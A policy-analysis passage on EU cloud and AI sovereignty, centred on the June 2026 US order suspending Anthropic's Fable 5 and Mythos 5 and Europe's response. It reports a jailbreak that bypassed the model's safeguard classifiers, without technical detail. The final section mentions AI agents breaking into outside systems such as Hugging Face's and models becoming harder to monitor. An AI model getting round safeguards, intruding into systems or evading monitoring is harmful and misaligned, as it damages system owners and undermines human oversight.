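The European Parliament's researchers found that several European organisations supported the proposal, while others, mostly from outside the EU, considered it discriminatory. Critics including the US Chamber of Commerce and ICLE call it protectionist.

ICLE expects the share of work at the highest sovereignty levels to grow beyond 10%, and thinks the pressure could spread to private markets. It also argues that CADA's requirements at those levels are impossible to meet. They call for independence from foreign governments and foreign supply chains, but in ICLE's view every provider of large cloud or AI services needs chips, software, models or something else controlled from abroad.

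The prediction that more work will move up the scale seems plausible for ministries, because an official who chooses too low a level may be blamed for a leak but is unlikely to be blamed for an expensive cloud. However, governments have to pay for this caution, which should limit it. In private markets, the European Commission expects regulated companies to copy public requirements and sees this as an advantage.

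ICLE's claim of impossibility is overstated, because the tests do not cover hardware, and levels 2 and 3 accept foreign software under conditions. Its argument is stronger at level 4, where the rule on software might exclude any service that uses Nvidia's programs. CMS, a law firm, objects more mildly, accepting that strict conditions deserve consideration for highly sensitive work but finding them a blunt and arguably ineffective way to deal with sovereignty risk.

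Defenders can answer that American companies could still sell at level 1 and perhaps at level 2, which would cover most public services. They can also note that the US Defense Department restricts who may operate clouds for its own sensitive data. The legal basis is an exception in the World Trade Organization's procurement agreement that lets governments protect public order and safety. The exception is convincing for a police database but harder to apply to the duty to use level 1 for everything, including information such as a swimming pool's opening hours. However, level 1 shuts out few companies from countries in the agreement.

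The charge of protectionism fits the added-value points much better than the assurance levels, because rewarding a bidder for European hardware doesn't protect data. The procurement agreement also forbids buyers to consider "offsets", which include the use of domestic content to encourage local development. The Commission could reply that the points are few and that foreign companies can earn them too. Still, the points would be an obvious first target if the US government challenged CADA.

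Open Future, a European research organisation that campaigns for digital public goods, has the opposite complaint, that CADA is too weak to change the market. A rough calculation supports this. If public bodies account for a fifth of cloud spending, and a tenth of their spending needs level 3 or 4, CADA would reserve 2% of the market for European companies. The hyperscalers hold 70%. But 2% is as much as SAP or Deutsche Telekom has now, so it could keep a good provider in business even if it had little effect on Amazon.

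Nextcloud, a German maker of open-source office software, and the European Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, object that CADA leaves out the private sector. Their members would gain from a wider law, but they have a point about the risk, since a cut-off at a private electricity company could do far more harm than one at a town hall. The preferred option in the European Commission's summary had included measures for essential private companies, but the proposal only lets those companies make assessments voluntarily and reserves the power to go further.

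The main argument against a general duty is that making most firms wait for a European service could easily cost them more than the protection is worth. A duty limited to power grids, payment systems and similar services would be easier to defend. The Commission could impose one by delegated act, though it seems odd to leave such an important decision to secondary law.

### The passage through Parliament and Council

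The governments had asked for something narrower than CADA. According to the European Commission, the Council called in December 2025 for common criteria for sovereign cloud services to address the risks of foreign dependence "for highly critical use cases". CADA has such criteria, but it also imposes level 1 on every public body and adds points for European content. The governments that argued over ownership rules in the cloud certificate will probably argue over level 3 too. Inside Global Tech expects the sovereignty rules to be one of the main disputes when the Council negotiates with the Parliament.

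The Parliament had urged the Commission to promote European providers and to define a sovereign cloud, so it is more likely to strengthen the proposal than to weaken it. By November 2026, the Parliament's work on the proposal had reached the draft report stage.

Public buyers would not notice the new rules for years. If the two institutions agreed by the end of 2027, CADA would start to apply around the end of 2028, a year after it entered into force, and the governments' first risk assessments would be due at the same time. A hospital that then had to change its cloud could take until the end of 2029 to do so.

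## June 2026: The US government suspends foreign access to two models

CADA's assurance levels are partly a precaution against a foreign government stopping a cloud service. That risk became real on 12 June 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreigners from using its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both off for everyone, including Americans, and customers could not use Fable 5 again until 1 July. According to *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, the order was the first known use of US export controls to restrict a particular frontier model.

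### From release to restoration

Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Trump administration. The Pentagon wanted contracts that let it use AI models for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic wanted exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that Trump told federal agencies in February to stop using the company's models. In early March the Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", which made the armed forces stop using Claude and barred defence contractors from using it in government work. Anthropic challenged the designation in court. The designation did not affect European customers, but it is one reason many people suspected the June order was a punishment.

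Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic released it to the public on 9 June as Fable 5, with extra safeguards. Smaller AI systems called classifiers detect risky requests, such as those about hacking, and pass them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 lacks some of these safeguards and went only to members of Project Glasswing, a small group of organisations that use it to defend important software and infrastructure.

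Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets round a model's safeguards. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, passed the finding to the government. Amazon is also a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) includes the government's version of what followed, given by David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI. He says the government asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused.

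The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. in Washington, or 11:21 p.m. in Brussels. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same evening, said the order covered foreigners inside and outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* (2026) reported that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, threatened criminal and civil penalties if Anthropic gave them access without a licence. Anthropic switched the models off within hours.

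On 26 June, Lutnick restored access to Mythos 5 for a list of organisations, including their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's foreign employees. He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June.

| Period | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 | Who could use older Claude models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 June | All customers | Project Glasswing members | All customers |
| 12 to 26 June | No customers | No customers | All customers |
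| 26 to 30 June | No customers | Selected US organisations | All customers |
| From 1 July | All customers | Selected US organisations, with Anthropic negotiating access for others | All customers |

In return, Anthropic agreed to tell the government about malicious use, to search for security risks and deal with them, and to help with standards for later models (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*). Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's method in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic also promised to give officials earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas important to national security, tell them quickly about serious jailbreaks, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. Some of this was work Anthropic was already doing with the government.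 None of the published commitments protects foreign customers from another suspension.

### Why using a model might count as exporting it

Export controls require companies to get the government's permission before sending certain things abroad. In the US, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the rules for civilian products that also have military uses. These rules cover physical goods such as chips, software, and "technology", which roughly means the information needed to develop, make or use a controlled product.

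The law counts some transfers as exports even though nothing leaves the country. Under BIS's *§ 734.13 Export*, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the US is a "deemed export" to the country where that person most recently became a citizen or permanent resident. If a French engineer at a chip company in California receives controlled designs from a colleague, the law treats this much like sending the designs to France, because the engineer could take the knowledge home. A foreigner with permanent residence in the US does not count as a foreign person under this rule.

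BIS normally makes new rules through a public process that takes months. It can avoid the delay by sending a company an "is informed" letter, which immediately imposes a licence requirement on a particular product. The government had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the letter to Anthropic, which Bloomberg published on 16 June. Lutnick relied partly on a regulation about military intelligence in a limited group of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, but he applied the licence requirement to foreigners from everywhere. He did not explain how users from countries such as Belgium or Canada were connected to military intelligence in the countries the regulation covers.

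Using a hosted model is also doubtful as a case of export. The weights would be fairly easy to treat as controlled technology, but they stay on the developer's servers, and a customer in Milan gets only text. BIS had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules and written that potential access to technology does not count as releasing it. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access. The bill would have been largely unnecessary if existing law clearly covered such access.

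The government could respond that foreigners can use a model's answers to train a rival model, a practice called distillation, so access gives away some of the technology. It could also treat certain answers as controlled technology, for example if they explain how to develop equipment for cyberattacks. The second argument seems better to me, but it would more easily justify blocking particular answers than banning every foreigner from using the model, even for ordinary tasks like writing a marketing plan.

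The company Legion Legaltech sued over the order on 23 June. The government lifted the controls a week later, which left the courts little time to decide the case. The order went further than Biden's repealed diffusion rule, which would not have restricted online use of closed models.

### Why Americans lost the models too

US law gave the government no obvious way to stop Americans from using Fable 5. Christakis reviews the alternatives in *The Anthropic episode*. The emergency law behind most US sanctions requires a threat that comes largely from abroad, and it protects the exchange of "informational materials", which might include a chatbot's answers. The Defense Production Act is better suited to making companies produce things than to making them withdraw a product. No law lets the government recall an AI model the way it can recall a medicine. An executive order of 2 June had set up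 government testing of advanced models before release, but the framework was voluntary. Export control was available immediately, and it works by distinguishing foreigners from Americans.

Anthropic could in principle have kept serving Americans, but it had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately. It would also have needed to know who was using the model through other companies' products. Greenberg Traurig warned clients that the restriction could apply to internal tools, automated agents and other systems that passed requests to Fable 5. A software company in Texas might have had to check the passports of its own staff and its customers' staff. With criminal penalties possible and no time to prepare, cutting off access for all users was the safe choice. Reddie suggests that it may also have served a political purpose, presumably because American customers would complain to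 their own government.

### How serious the jailbreak was

Sacks described the jailbreak as making a cyber weapon usable. Anthropic said the jailbreak had only got Fable 5 to do routine defensive security work, which the classifiers blocked as a precaution. Other models the company tested, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, found the same software flaws.

Anthropic had strong reasons to play the problem down, since it was preparing to sell shares to the public and investors had recently valued it at $965 billion. But some evidence from the government's side supports its account. Christakis cites a *New York Times* report that some officials later considered the document behind the alarm misleading. According to Anthropic, government researchers at CAISI also tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong.

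The officials' general worry was more reasonable than their case against this jailbreak. Anthropic expects that somebody will eventually find a universal jailbreak, one that bypasses a model's safeguards for a wide range of dangerous tasks. Britain's AI Security Institute had already made some progress towards one for Fable 5 in a short test before the launch. Anthropic had also spent months telling the public how dangerous this kind of model could be. Peter Girnus, a security researcher quoted by Kahn, said that a company that keeps describing its product as a munition should expect a government to believe it.

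The government may have had another motive. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions a report that officials feared a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. That report relied on a single source, and Anthropic said the government had never raised the issue.

### What customers lost and kept

Customers lost a model they had been able to use for three days. They kept Opus 4.8 and Anthropic's other models, and the order did not apply to OpenAI, Google or any other provider. Most companies could go back to what they had been using on 8 June.

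Losing access to Fable 5 mattered for some work. The payments company Stripe had reported that the model changed a program of 50 million lines in one day, a job that would have taken a team more than two months by hand. Subscribers also lost ten of the 14 days of Fable 5 that Anthropic had promised them at no extra cost, though it later gave them another week with tighter limits. Companies whose software automatically switched to the newest model had to find where it did so and redirect it to another model.

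Customers who bought Fable 5 through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services also lost access. A European operator running the model under licence, as in the hospital's arrangement (b), would probably have had to stop too. The licence requirement also covered re-exports from one foreign country to another and transfers within a country. By contrast, anyone who had downloaded Kimi K2.7 could keep using it.

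When Fable 5 returned in July, its new classifier more often misclassified ordinary programming and debugging requests as dangerous and sent them to Opus 4.8. The US government had therefore exercised two of the four powers that worry European buyers, by stopping the service and by indirectly causing a slight change to the model.

The clearest documented effect on a European public body was that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, lost access to Mythos. The loss mattered because Mythos helps defenders find weaknesses before attackers do. Anthropic's foreign employees also lost access, including those in allied countries such as Britain. Some early testers, including the American companies Dragos and Cisco, kept an older preview version (Constantin, 2026, *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*).

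Most of the more alarming claims were predictions. On 14 June the European AI Forum, an umbrella group representing more than 3,000 AI companies, warned that hospitals, energy providers, courts and banks could lose their American AI systems at any moment. But the Forum's *No Surprise, No Wake-Up Call* (2026) does not name a hospital or bank that had lost a service. A hospital that used Opus 4.8 to summarise records might not have noticed the suspension. The Forum may be right about what an order broader than the June one would do.

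### Two readings of the order

The European AI Forum took the order as proof that Europeans' access to the best models depends on Washington. One official's signature was enough to suspend access, and Europeans had no warning, no right of appeal and no say. The Forum argued that access would depend on citizenship if the US treated later models the same way. It called for a summit, triple the public investment in European models, and a preference for European suppliers in public purchasing. Its members would benefit from the last two.

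French politicians from the far right to the far left said much the same. Philippe Latombe, who had questioned the American cloud companies at the National Assembly, called the order a clear case of a "kill switch". In *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), the French AI and Digital Council, which advises the government on AI, described a suspension for non-US users and warned against playing it down. Its description omits the American users who also lost the models that evening.

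Nick Reiners of the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), an American think tank, thinks Europeans misread what happened. *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears* (Reiners, 2026) describes the order as a hasty reaction to an alleged jailbreak, carried out with the only tool the administration had. Reiners adds that cutting off customers would be a poor way to coerce allies, because it would harm some of America's most profitable companies and Washington has less self-destructive ways to apply pressure.

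These readings conflict less than they seem to, because the Forum is mostly describing what the US government can do and Reiners is describing its intent.

The Forum is right about capability. The government withdrew a leading model from the whole world in one evening, without a new law, a court order or a public explanation. The government's doubtful legal position made no difference at first, because Anthropic obeyed the order despite disagreeing with it. Before June, Europeans who feared a cut-off had to argue from smaller cases, such as the ICC prosecutor's lost email account. The June order showed that the US could cut off a frontier model, but not whether it could keep far more services switched off for months.

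The evidence on intent favours Reiners. The administration had first tried to get Anthropic to pause the release for everyone, according to an official whom Axios quoted in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. A government that wanted to hurt Europe would be unlikely to start by asking Anthropic to withhold the model from Americans too. Christakis also argues that the restriction on foreigners was a result of the legal tool the government used, not its aim. That argument is convincing for the first two weeks but less so for the days after 26 June, when selected American organisations had Mythos 5 back and European members of Project Glasswing were still waiting. Putting Americans first may have been caution, but the legal tool did not require it, since Lutnick could have put allied organisations on the list too.

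It is harder to say whether the administration feared the jailbreak or wanted to punish Anthropic. Rozenshtein reports that the administration had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities, and that Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, celebrated the order. A senior official told Fox Business that the company's "recklessness" had led to the controls (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Both motives probably played a part, and neither is reassuring for a company in Rotterdam, which could lose access to a model because of a dispute between an American developer and its government that has nothing to do with Europe.

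### How likely it is to happen again

One case isn't enough to estimate a probability, but this one makes another short interruption to a new American model look quite likely. It provides much less evidence about whether Washington would cut Europe off from all American AI in a trade dispute.

How often the government restricts models will depend on how it decides that one is too dangerous, and Hoefer distinguishes two possible tests. Under the first, officials would restrict a model only if it let an adversary do something that other available models could not. Restrictions would then be rare, and Fable 5 would probably have stayed online, since other models could reproduce what Amazon had found. Under the second, officials would restrict any model with a dangerous ability, even if rival models had it too. That might cover nearly every frontier model. The government can argue for the second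 test on the grounds that nobody can take back an ability once it has spread, and this test is also easier to apply. Hoefer wrote that there was no published standard linking safety test results to restrictions.

The US government has a reason not to use such orders often, because they hurt American companies. Rozenshtein thought a long ban could shake confidence in the whole US AI industry, and the administration reversed the order within 18 days. Because Anthropic has promised the government earlier access, officials may also raise their objections before a release. European customers would then get some models late instead of losing them suddenly. They could plan for a delay much more easily, though they would also be much less likely to notice it.

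But Reiners wrote in October that US controls on frontier models had only tightened since June. Roberto Viola, the Commission's most senior digital official, had asked Washington to guarantee future access to American chips and models, but returned to Brussels without even an informal guarantee.

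## July to December 2026: European contingency plans and the dispute with Washington

Washington had not ruled out another withdrawal, so the European Commission had to plan for one. On 7 July 2026, six days after Anthropic's customers got Fable 5 back, it adopted a plan on AI and cybersecurity. By then the June order no longer looked like an isolated accident, because the US government had also restricted OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and then lifted the restrictions, as The Record's *EU unveils cyber plan to reduce reliance on foreign AI systems* reports.

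### The July plan

The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) mainly concerns models that are good at finding software flaws, an ability that both defenders and attackers can use. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had lost access to one such model, Mythos, in June. The plan contains nine actions and has no legal force. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, told reporters that no new legislation would accompany it.

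Developers often give their most dangerous models to a few chosen organisations first, as Anthropic did with Mythos. The Commission accepts that safety can justify this, but complains that developers rarely explain how they choose who gets access. It wanted to write a "European Blueprint for structured access" with ENISA by the end of 2026, setting out criteria for access by EU institutions, national authorities, operators of critical infrastructure, security companies and researchers. The blueprint would also set security conditions, because anyone who stole a water company's login could use the model to attack water companies.

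A Dutch water company that wanted to use such a model to check the software that controls its pumps would currently have to ask the developer, with no guarantee of access. Under the Blueprint, it could show that it met published criteria, and a common procedure would help the developer approve it quickly. Developers would also tell the EU early about planned restricted releases. They could still say no, because the Blueprint creates no new obligations for them. Their main incentive to follow it is that the EU's code of practice for AI developers suggests limiting early access as a safety measure, so following the Blueprint might help them show that they comply with the code.

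Criteria like these would make developers' choices fairer, but they would not have helped in June, when ENISA already had access to Mythos and the US government took it away.

The Blueprint is also supposed to define what the EU will do if "a provider or a third-country authority" restricts or withdraws a model. The Commission left the measures for later, but other parts of the plan suggest what they might be. ENISA and the Joint Research Centre were to open a secure platform by the end of 2026 where public authorities and infrastructure operators could test models on tasks such as finding and repairing flaws. The Commission and member states also wanted to make the EU's AI factories available for running advanced models. The platform and the factories could give Europe a list of tested substitutes and somewhere to run them.

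The substitutes would have to be open-weight models. Users of the testing platform supply their own access keys for closed models, so an American order would stop those models there too. Epoch AI estimated that in October the best open-weight model was still six or seven months behind on cybersecurity. For a power company, falling back on one would be far better than having no model, but it would be at a disadvantage if its attackers had newer ones.

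If Europeans need timely access to a frontier model for general use, the Commission and member states will "explore" buying it together, as the EU did with Covid vaccines. A joint buyer could probably get better prices than a single hospital, and better terms, such as a year's notice before the developer retires a model or a right to keep using the old version.

However, a contract with a developer doesn't bind the developer's government, and the vaccine purchases also showed that a government under pressure will block exports even to a friendly country. In March 2021 Italy used new EU export rules to stop AstraZeneca from sending 250,000 doses to Australia. Joint purchasing would therefore help against a developer's power over price and terms, and perhaps over changes to the model, but hardly at all against an order like the one in June.

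The Commission acknowledged that Europe would remain dependent on models that others could "suddenly switch off" unless it built its own. It estimated that doing so would cost hundreds of billions of euros, mostly from private investors. The Commission itself could offer only €200 million for research on AI and cybersecurity by the end of the current EU budget, and €100 million for young defence-technology companies. Meta alone was expected to invest about $125 billion in 2026, according to The Record.

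The Commission had also chosen the EUROPA consortium to build an open-source model in all 24 official EU languages, using the EU's supercomputers. The model could be very useful to a Slovenian ministry even if it was never close to the frontier. But in July the affordable parts of the plan, such as testing and preparing substitutes, were also the most likely to work.

### Austria's invitation to Anthropic

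On 30 June, the day Washington lifted its controls, *Austria Urges EU to Explore Hosting Anthropic After US AI Access Restrictions* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that Austria was urging the EU to look into hosting Anthropic. "Hosting" could mean anything from renting a data centre to moving the company's headquarters, and these have very different legal effects.

| What Anthropic would move | What would change | What would stay the same |
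|---|---|---|
| Servers | Customers' data and a copy of the weights would be in the EU, within reach of European courts | Anthropic would still have to obey US orders, including orders to switch the servers off |
| Servers, plus a European subsidiary with its own staff | European engineers could physically keep the service running, and EU law could require the subsidiary to do so | An American parent would own the subsidiary, and US export rules would still cover the weights |
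| Headquarters and future development | The US government would lose its most direct hold over the company | US rules would still cover models made in America, and US courts could still reach a company with large American sales |

Export rules are the main obstacle. US controls generally apply to American technology wherever it is, and the June order covered transfers between foreign countries and even within a single country. Anthropic's Austrian subsidiary would therefore have needed a licence to let Austrians use a copy of Fable 5 in Vienna. Sending the weights there would also be an export, so the Commerce Department could require a licence for the move. A government that had just forbidden Anthropic's own foreign employees to use the model would probably require one.

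A model that Europeans developed in Europe from the start would have a much better claim to be free of US control, but Washington could still try to regulate it if it was trained on advanced chips made with American technology. Biden's diffusion rule, since repealed, would have covered the weights of some powerful models that companies trained abroad on such chips, and a later administration could write a similar rule.

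A move would have a limited effect on how EU rules apply to Anthropic. The EU's AI Act already applies to any developer that sells a general-purpose model in the EU. The proposed Cloud and AI Development Act would keep Anthropic out of level 3 as long as Americans controlled the company, even if its head office were in Salzburg.

Anthropic also had little reason to go, because it was preparing to sell shares to the public and Amazon supplied it with money and computing power. The EU could more realistically try to persuade Anthropic to license a copy of its model to an independent European operator. Like the hospital's arrangement (b), this would protect confidentiality much better than it would protect against a cut-off.

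### The guarantees Europe asked for

European leaders had first raised the matter with Trump at the G7 summit in Evian, France, a few days after the June order. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were also on the guest list. *Europe's AI Sovereignty Push Gains Urgency After Anthropic Restrictions* (Jungco, 2026) reports that Ursula von der Leyen told them it was in both sides' interest for Europeans to have safe use of the best models. She pointed out that Europe and America already relied on each other's technology and financial systems.

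Participants at the summit also discussed a "trusted partner" scheme, which would presumably let approved countries or organisations keep access to models that Washington restricted for others. The list of American organisations that got Mythos back on 26 June was a similar arrangement on a small scale. A scheme for whole countries would have raised an old problem for the EU, since Biden's list of favoured chip buyers had included only ten of its members. By October the idea had led to nothing that reassured Reiners, who thought Washington could calm European fears simply by guaranteeing access.

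In December 2025 the US launched Pax Silica, a group of initially seven countries that want to secure the supply of everything AI needs, from minerals and chips to data centres, and to depend less on China. Several EU countries wanted to join on their own, which put pressure on Brussels to join for all of them. According to Newswav's *The EU is set to join US-led chip alliance 'Pax Silica'*, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands firmly supported joining, while France and several others wanted to know whether membership would limit the EU's freedom to set its own rules.

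On 3 June, the day the Commission proposed its law on cloud and AI, member states' ambassadors were due to approve membership. Agence Europe's *EU Member States set to authorise Commission to have EU join US* reports that the Commission had sent them a statement beforehand. It said that the declaration was not legally binding, that the EU remained free to regulate, and that the Commission would consult governments before anything important changed. The Commission also said it was joining on the understanding that the joint trade statement of August 2025 guaranteed Europe's access to advanced chips. This was a generous reading, because the trade statement mostly recorded that the EU would buy $40 billion of chips, which did not oblige the US to supply them. The Commission seems to have known this, as it also promised to ask Washington for confirmation.

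| What Europeans wanted | What they had by October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Freedom to make their own rules | A non-binding declaration, and the Commission's statement that the EU's autonomy was untouched |
| No duty to copy US export controls, for example on ASML's machines | Informal assurances |
| Advanced chips without export restrictions | The Commission's reading of the 2025 trade statement, but no US guarantee |
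| Continued access to frontier models | No guarantee, even an informal one |

The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) announced the signature on 25 June and said such cooperation would contribute to the EU's technological sovereignty. Mythos was still switched off for everyone that day. Roberto Viola signed for the EU in Washington, where he first asked for access to American chips and models. Startmag's *All about Pax Silica, the American anti-China alliance for artificial intelligence* adds that eastern member states, most of which Biden's rule had excluded from the favoured group, had particularly wanted guarantees on chips.

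The Next Web's *The EU signs up to Pax Silica* reports that France had called the pact "colonisation". In its account, supporters thought Europe could not make enough advanced chips by itself and would do better to influence the group's rules from inside, while critics thought signing would tie Europe to American technology and export controls. Both sides seem to expect too much of a non-binding declaration, which neither gave Washington new power to cut Europe off nor gave Europe a right to complain if Washington did.

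The more serious criticism is that the EU signed before it got the guarantee it most wanted. It had some leverage because Washington needs ASML's machines and wanted Europe's support against China. But its bargaining position was weaker than that suggests, since the Netherlands, where ASML is based, was among the countries keenest to join. Verfassungsblog (2026), a legal blog, also objects that the European Parliament held no debate before the EU joined and that nobody published an assessment of the effects. These omissions are fairly minor for a non-binding declaration, but they would become serious if the group began to make important decisions.

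### The November declaration

In November the US government tried to broaden Pax Silica. On the 15th, ten countries, including the US, Japan, India and Britain, signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. According to Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026), their main commitment is to treat protecting critical technology supply chains as a shared task.

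No EU country was among the ten. Three days earlier, *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (Euronews, 2026) had listed EU governments' concerns: vague definitions, a disagreement over how to refer to superintelligence, and the risk to the EU's freedom to regulate.

凤凰网's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026), a Chinese report based partly on the *Financial Times*, says the declaration defines "sensitive technology" to include software, know-how, parts and raw materials, and "critical infrastructure" to include ports, energy systems and digital platforms. The signatories also promise to resist economic coercion and "non-market" practices. An American official could use these terms to argue that a country which had promised to protect digital platforms should not fine one, or that a preference for European cloud providers was a non-market practice. The argument would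 have no legal force, but it could be awkward in a trade negotiation.

The State Department also proposed five working groups, but the declaration has no common list of controlled technologies and no binding limits on exports to China. On 16 November 凤凰网 reported that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the Commission were likely to sign within days. If that was correct, the Europeans objected more to the wording than to joining.

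### Helberg's argument

Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, designed Pax Silica and has made the fullest American case against building national AI stacks. In *The Digital Sovereignty Trap*, he criticises the United Nations for encouraging every country to have its own computers, data and models. He doesn't mention the EU, but Reiners reads the essay as rejecting Europe's plans too.

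Helberg applies a popular Silicon Valley idea to countries. The idea is that a company that copies an existing product enters a crowded market and earns very little, while one that creates something new has no competitors and keeps the profits. He argues that if forty governments each pay for a national cloud and a national model, they will get forty small, unprofitable copies of last year's technology while American companies work on next year's. He therefore thinks a country should buy the best technology from partners it trusts and put its talent into something new, an approach he calls "innovation sovereignty".

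Helberg's example is 5G mobile networks. The US had no large maker of 5G equipment and did not try to create one. It bought the equipment from allies, and American companies concentrated on the cloud services, software and AI that use the networks. He also argues that a model will be out of date within a year, and that a country's lasting advantage is what its own companies learn from using AI, which nobody else can copy.

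The argument about duplication is strong, because twenty-seven national frontier models would waste European money. Few people in Brussels want them, and the Commission's proposed law would instead let groups of at least three countries pool their computing time for one model. Meyers (2026), in *Europe’s Tech Sovereignty Package is about reducing risk, not building strength*, reaches a similar conclusion to Helberg's. He thinks Europe should worry less about moving demand to local suppliers and more about creating technology that the rest of the world depends on. ASML is an example of how useful such technology can be.

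But Helberg doesn't discuss what a buyer should do if a trusted partner stops delivering, which was the question Europeans were asking after June. The 5G example is weaker than it seems because American networks could choose among Sweden's Ericsson, Finland's Nokia and South Korea's Samsung. If Sweden had stopped exports, they could have bought from Finland. The leading closed-model developers are all American, so one government can stop them all from exporting. The US also paid its smaller telephone companies billions of dollars to remove Chinese equipment because it feared how Beijing might use it.

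The US government has also paid for duplication when it thought the risk was large enough. The CHIPS Act of 2022 set aside $39 billion to get chip factories built in the US, although TSMC already made excellent chips in Taiwan. That decision is easy to defend as insurance, though it would be hard to justify on Helberg's principles.

The European answer is that sovereignty does not require rebuilding everything. The EU Member States wrote in their Berlin declaration that it "does not mean isolation or protectionism". Ana Paula Assis of IBM, an American company that sells to these customers, made a similar point during the week of the G7 summit. Jungco quotes her as saying that sovereignty is "about having control where it matters", wherever the technology comes from. A hospital that keeps an open-weight model for emergencies is not copying anything and can still buy American models for everyday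 use. Helberg's argument hardly applies to this kind of sovereignty, though it does count against some of the more expensive plans, including parts of EuroStack.

US diplomats were meanwhile opposing much milder measures than national models. *How Trump's Data Regulation Crackdown Undermines Digital Sovereignty* (Görgen, 2026) describes a State Department cable of 18 February, signed by Marco Rubio, that reportedly told diplomats to oppose other countries' rules on keeping data at home. The cable called such rules a threat to AI services and cloud computing. Since Washington also objects to data-storage rules, it probably wants more than to save its allies from wasteful investment.

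### An envoy's deadline, and a partner in Canada

In June the EU had appointed Jim Hagemann Snabe, a Danish former co-chief executive of SAP, as its special envoy for industrial AI. His report was due in March 2027, but because AI was advancing quickly, he presented a first version, called a blueprint, to von der Leyen on 30 November 2026. He estimated that Europe had 12 to 18 months to catch up with the US and China (Euronews, *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China*, 2026).

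Snabe proposes using AI in fields where Europe already has strong companies or good data, such as health, transport, farming, defence and manufacturing, rather than building a European copy of ChatGPT. EUbusiness' *Europe must seize opportunity of AI to drive growth* (2026) describes ten initiatives, each with a goal for 2030 and steps for the next 12 months. Snabe also calls for simpler rules, more data sharing, certification of AI models and better financing. Much of this would please Helberg, who also tells countries to build on what they know best.

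One of Snabe's goals is for Europe to have 15% of the world's computing capacity. The EU already has about 20% of the world's data-centre capacity, but AI computing is much more concentrated. Among the large AI computers that Epoch AI could identify in 2025, the US had about three quarters of the computing power and China had 15%, leaving about 10% for all other countries. If these shares are roughly right, Europe's AI computing capacity would have to grow much faster than that of the US to reach Snabe's goal.

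The estimate of 12 to 18 months is best read as a warning, because hardly any of the EU's own measures would be ready in time. The period would end between November 2027 and May 2028. The Cloud and AI Development Act would begin to apply around the end of 2028 on an optimistic timetable. Nobody had started to build a gigafactory by the end of 2025. In the week before the blueprint, the Commission had at least proposed a Sovereign Tech Equity Fund to bring private investors into expensive projects, but the proposal was part of a larger quantum technology law that had yet to go through Parliament and Council. The Commission then said it would review Snabe's recommendations.

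If Europe had only 18 months to catch up at the frontier, it would almost certainly fail. The deadline makes more sense for industrial use, where a manufacturer can install a model in months and being first helps a company gain data and customers. But success in industry could also increase Europe's dependence if most factories used American models.

The EU also planned a new partnership with Canada. Reiners describes both as wanting more bargaining power and alternatives to American AI. Canada had faced the same problem in June, because the order also treated its citizens as foreigners. Its strengths include Cohere, the model developer that Germany's Aleph Alpha agreed to join, and plenty of hydroelectric power for data centres.

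Canada would be a useful second source of models for a European ministry, especially if an operator in Europe ran them. It would help much less with chips, because Canadian companies also buy theirs from Nvidia. Canada's economy is roughly a tenth the size of the EU's and depends heavily on exports to the US, so it might find American pressure even harder to resist than Europe does. The partnership would therefore reduce Europe's dependence on American developers much more than its dependence on the American government.

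### Regulating the suppliers

While the European Commission was asking Washington for access to American models, it was also gaining the power to enforce the AI Act's duties on the companies that make them, starting on 2 August 2026. According to its July plan, the Commission can require developers of the most powerful models to provide information, give it access to a model for testing, and take measures to reduce risks. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, and can also ask it to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

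The Commission soon had cause to use the first of these powers, because agents built on American models had broken into outside computer systems, including those of Hugging Face. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission sent questions to OpenAI and Anthropic in November, after an earlier round. It asked how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

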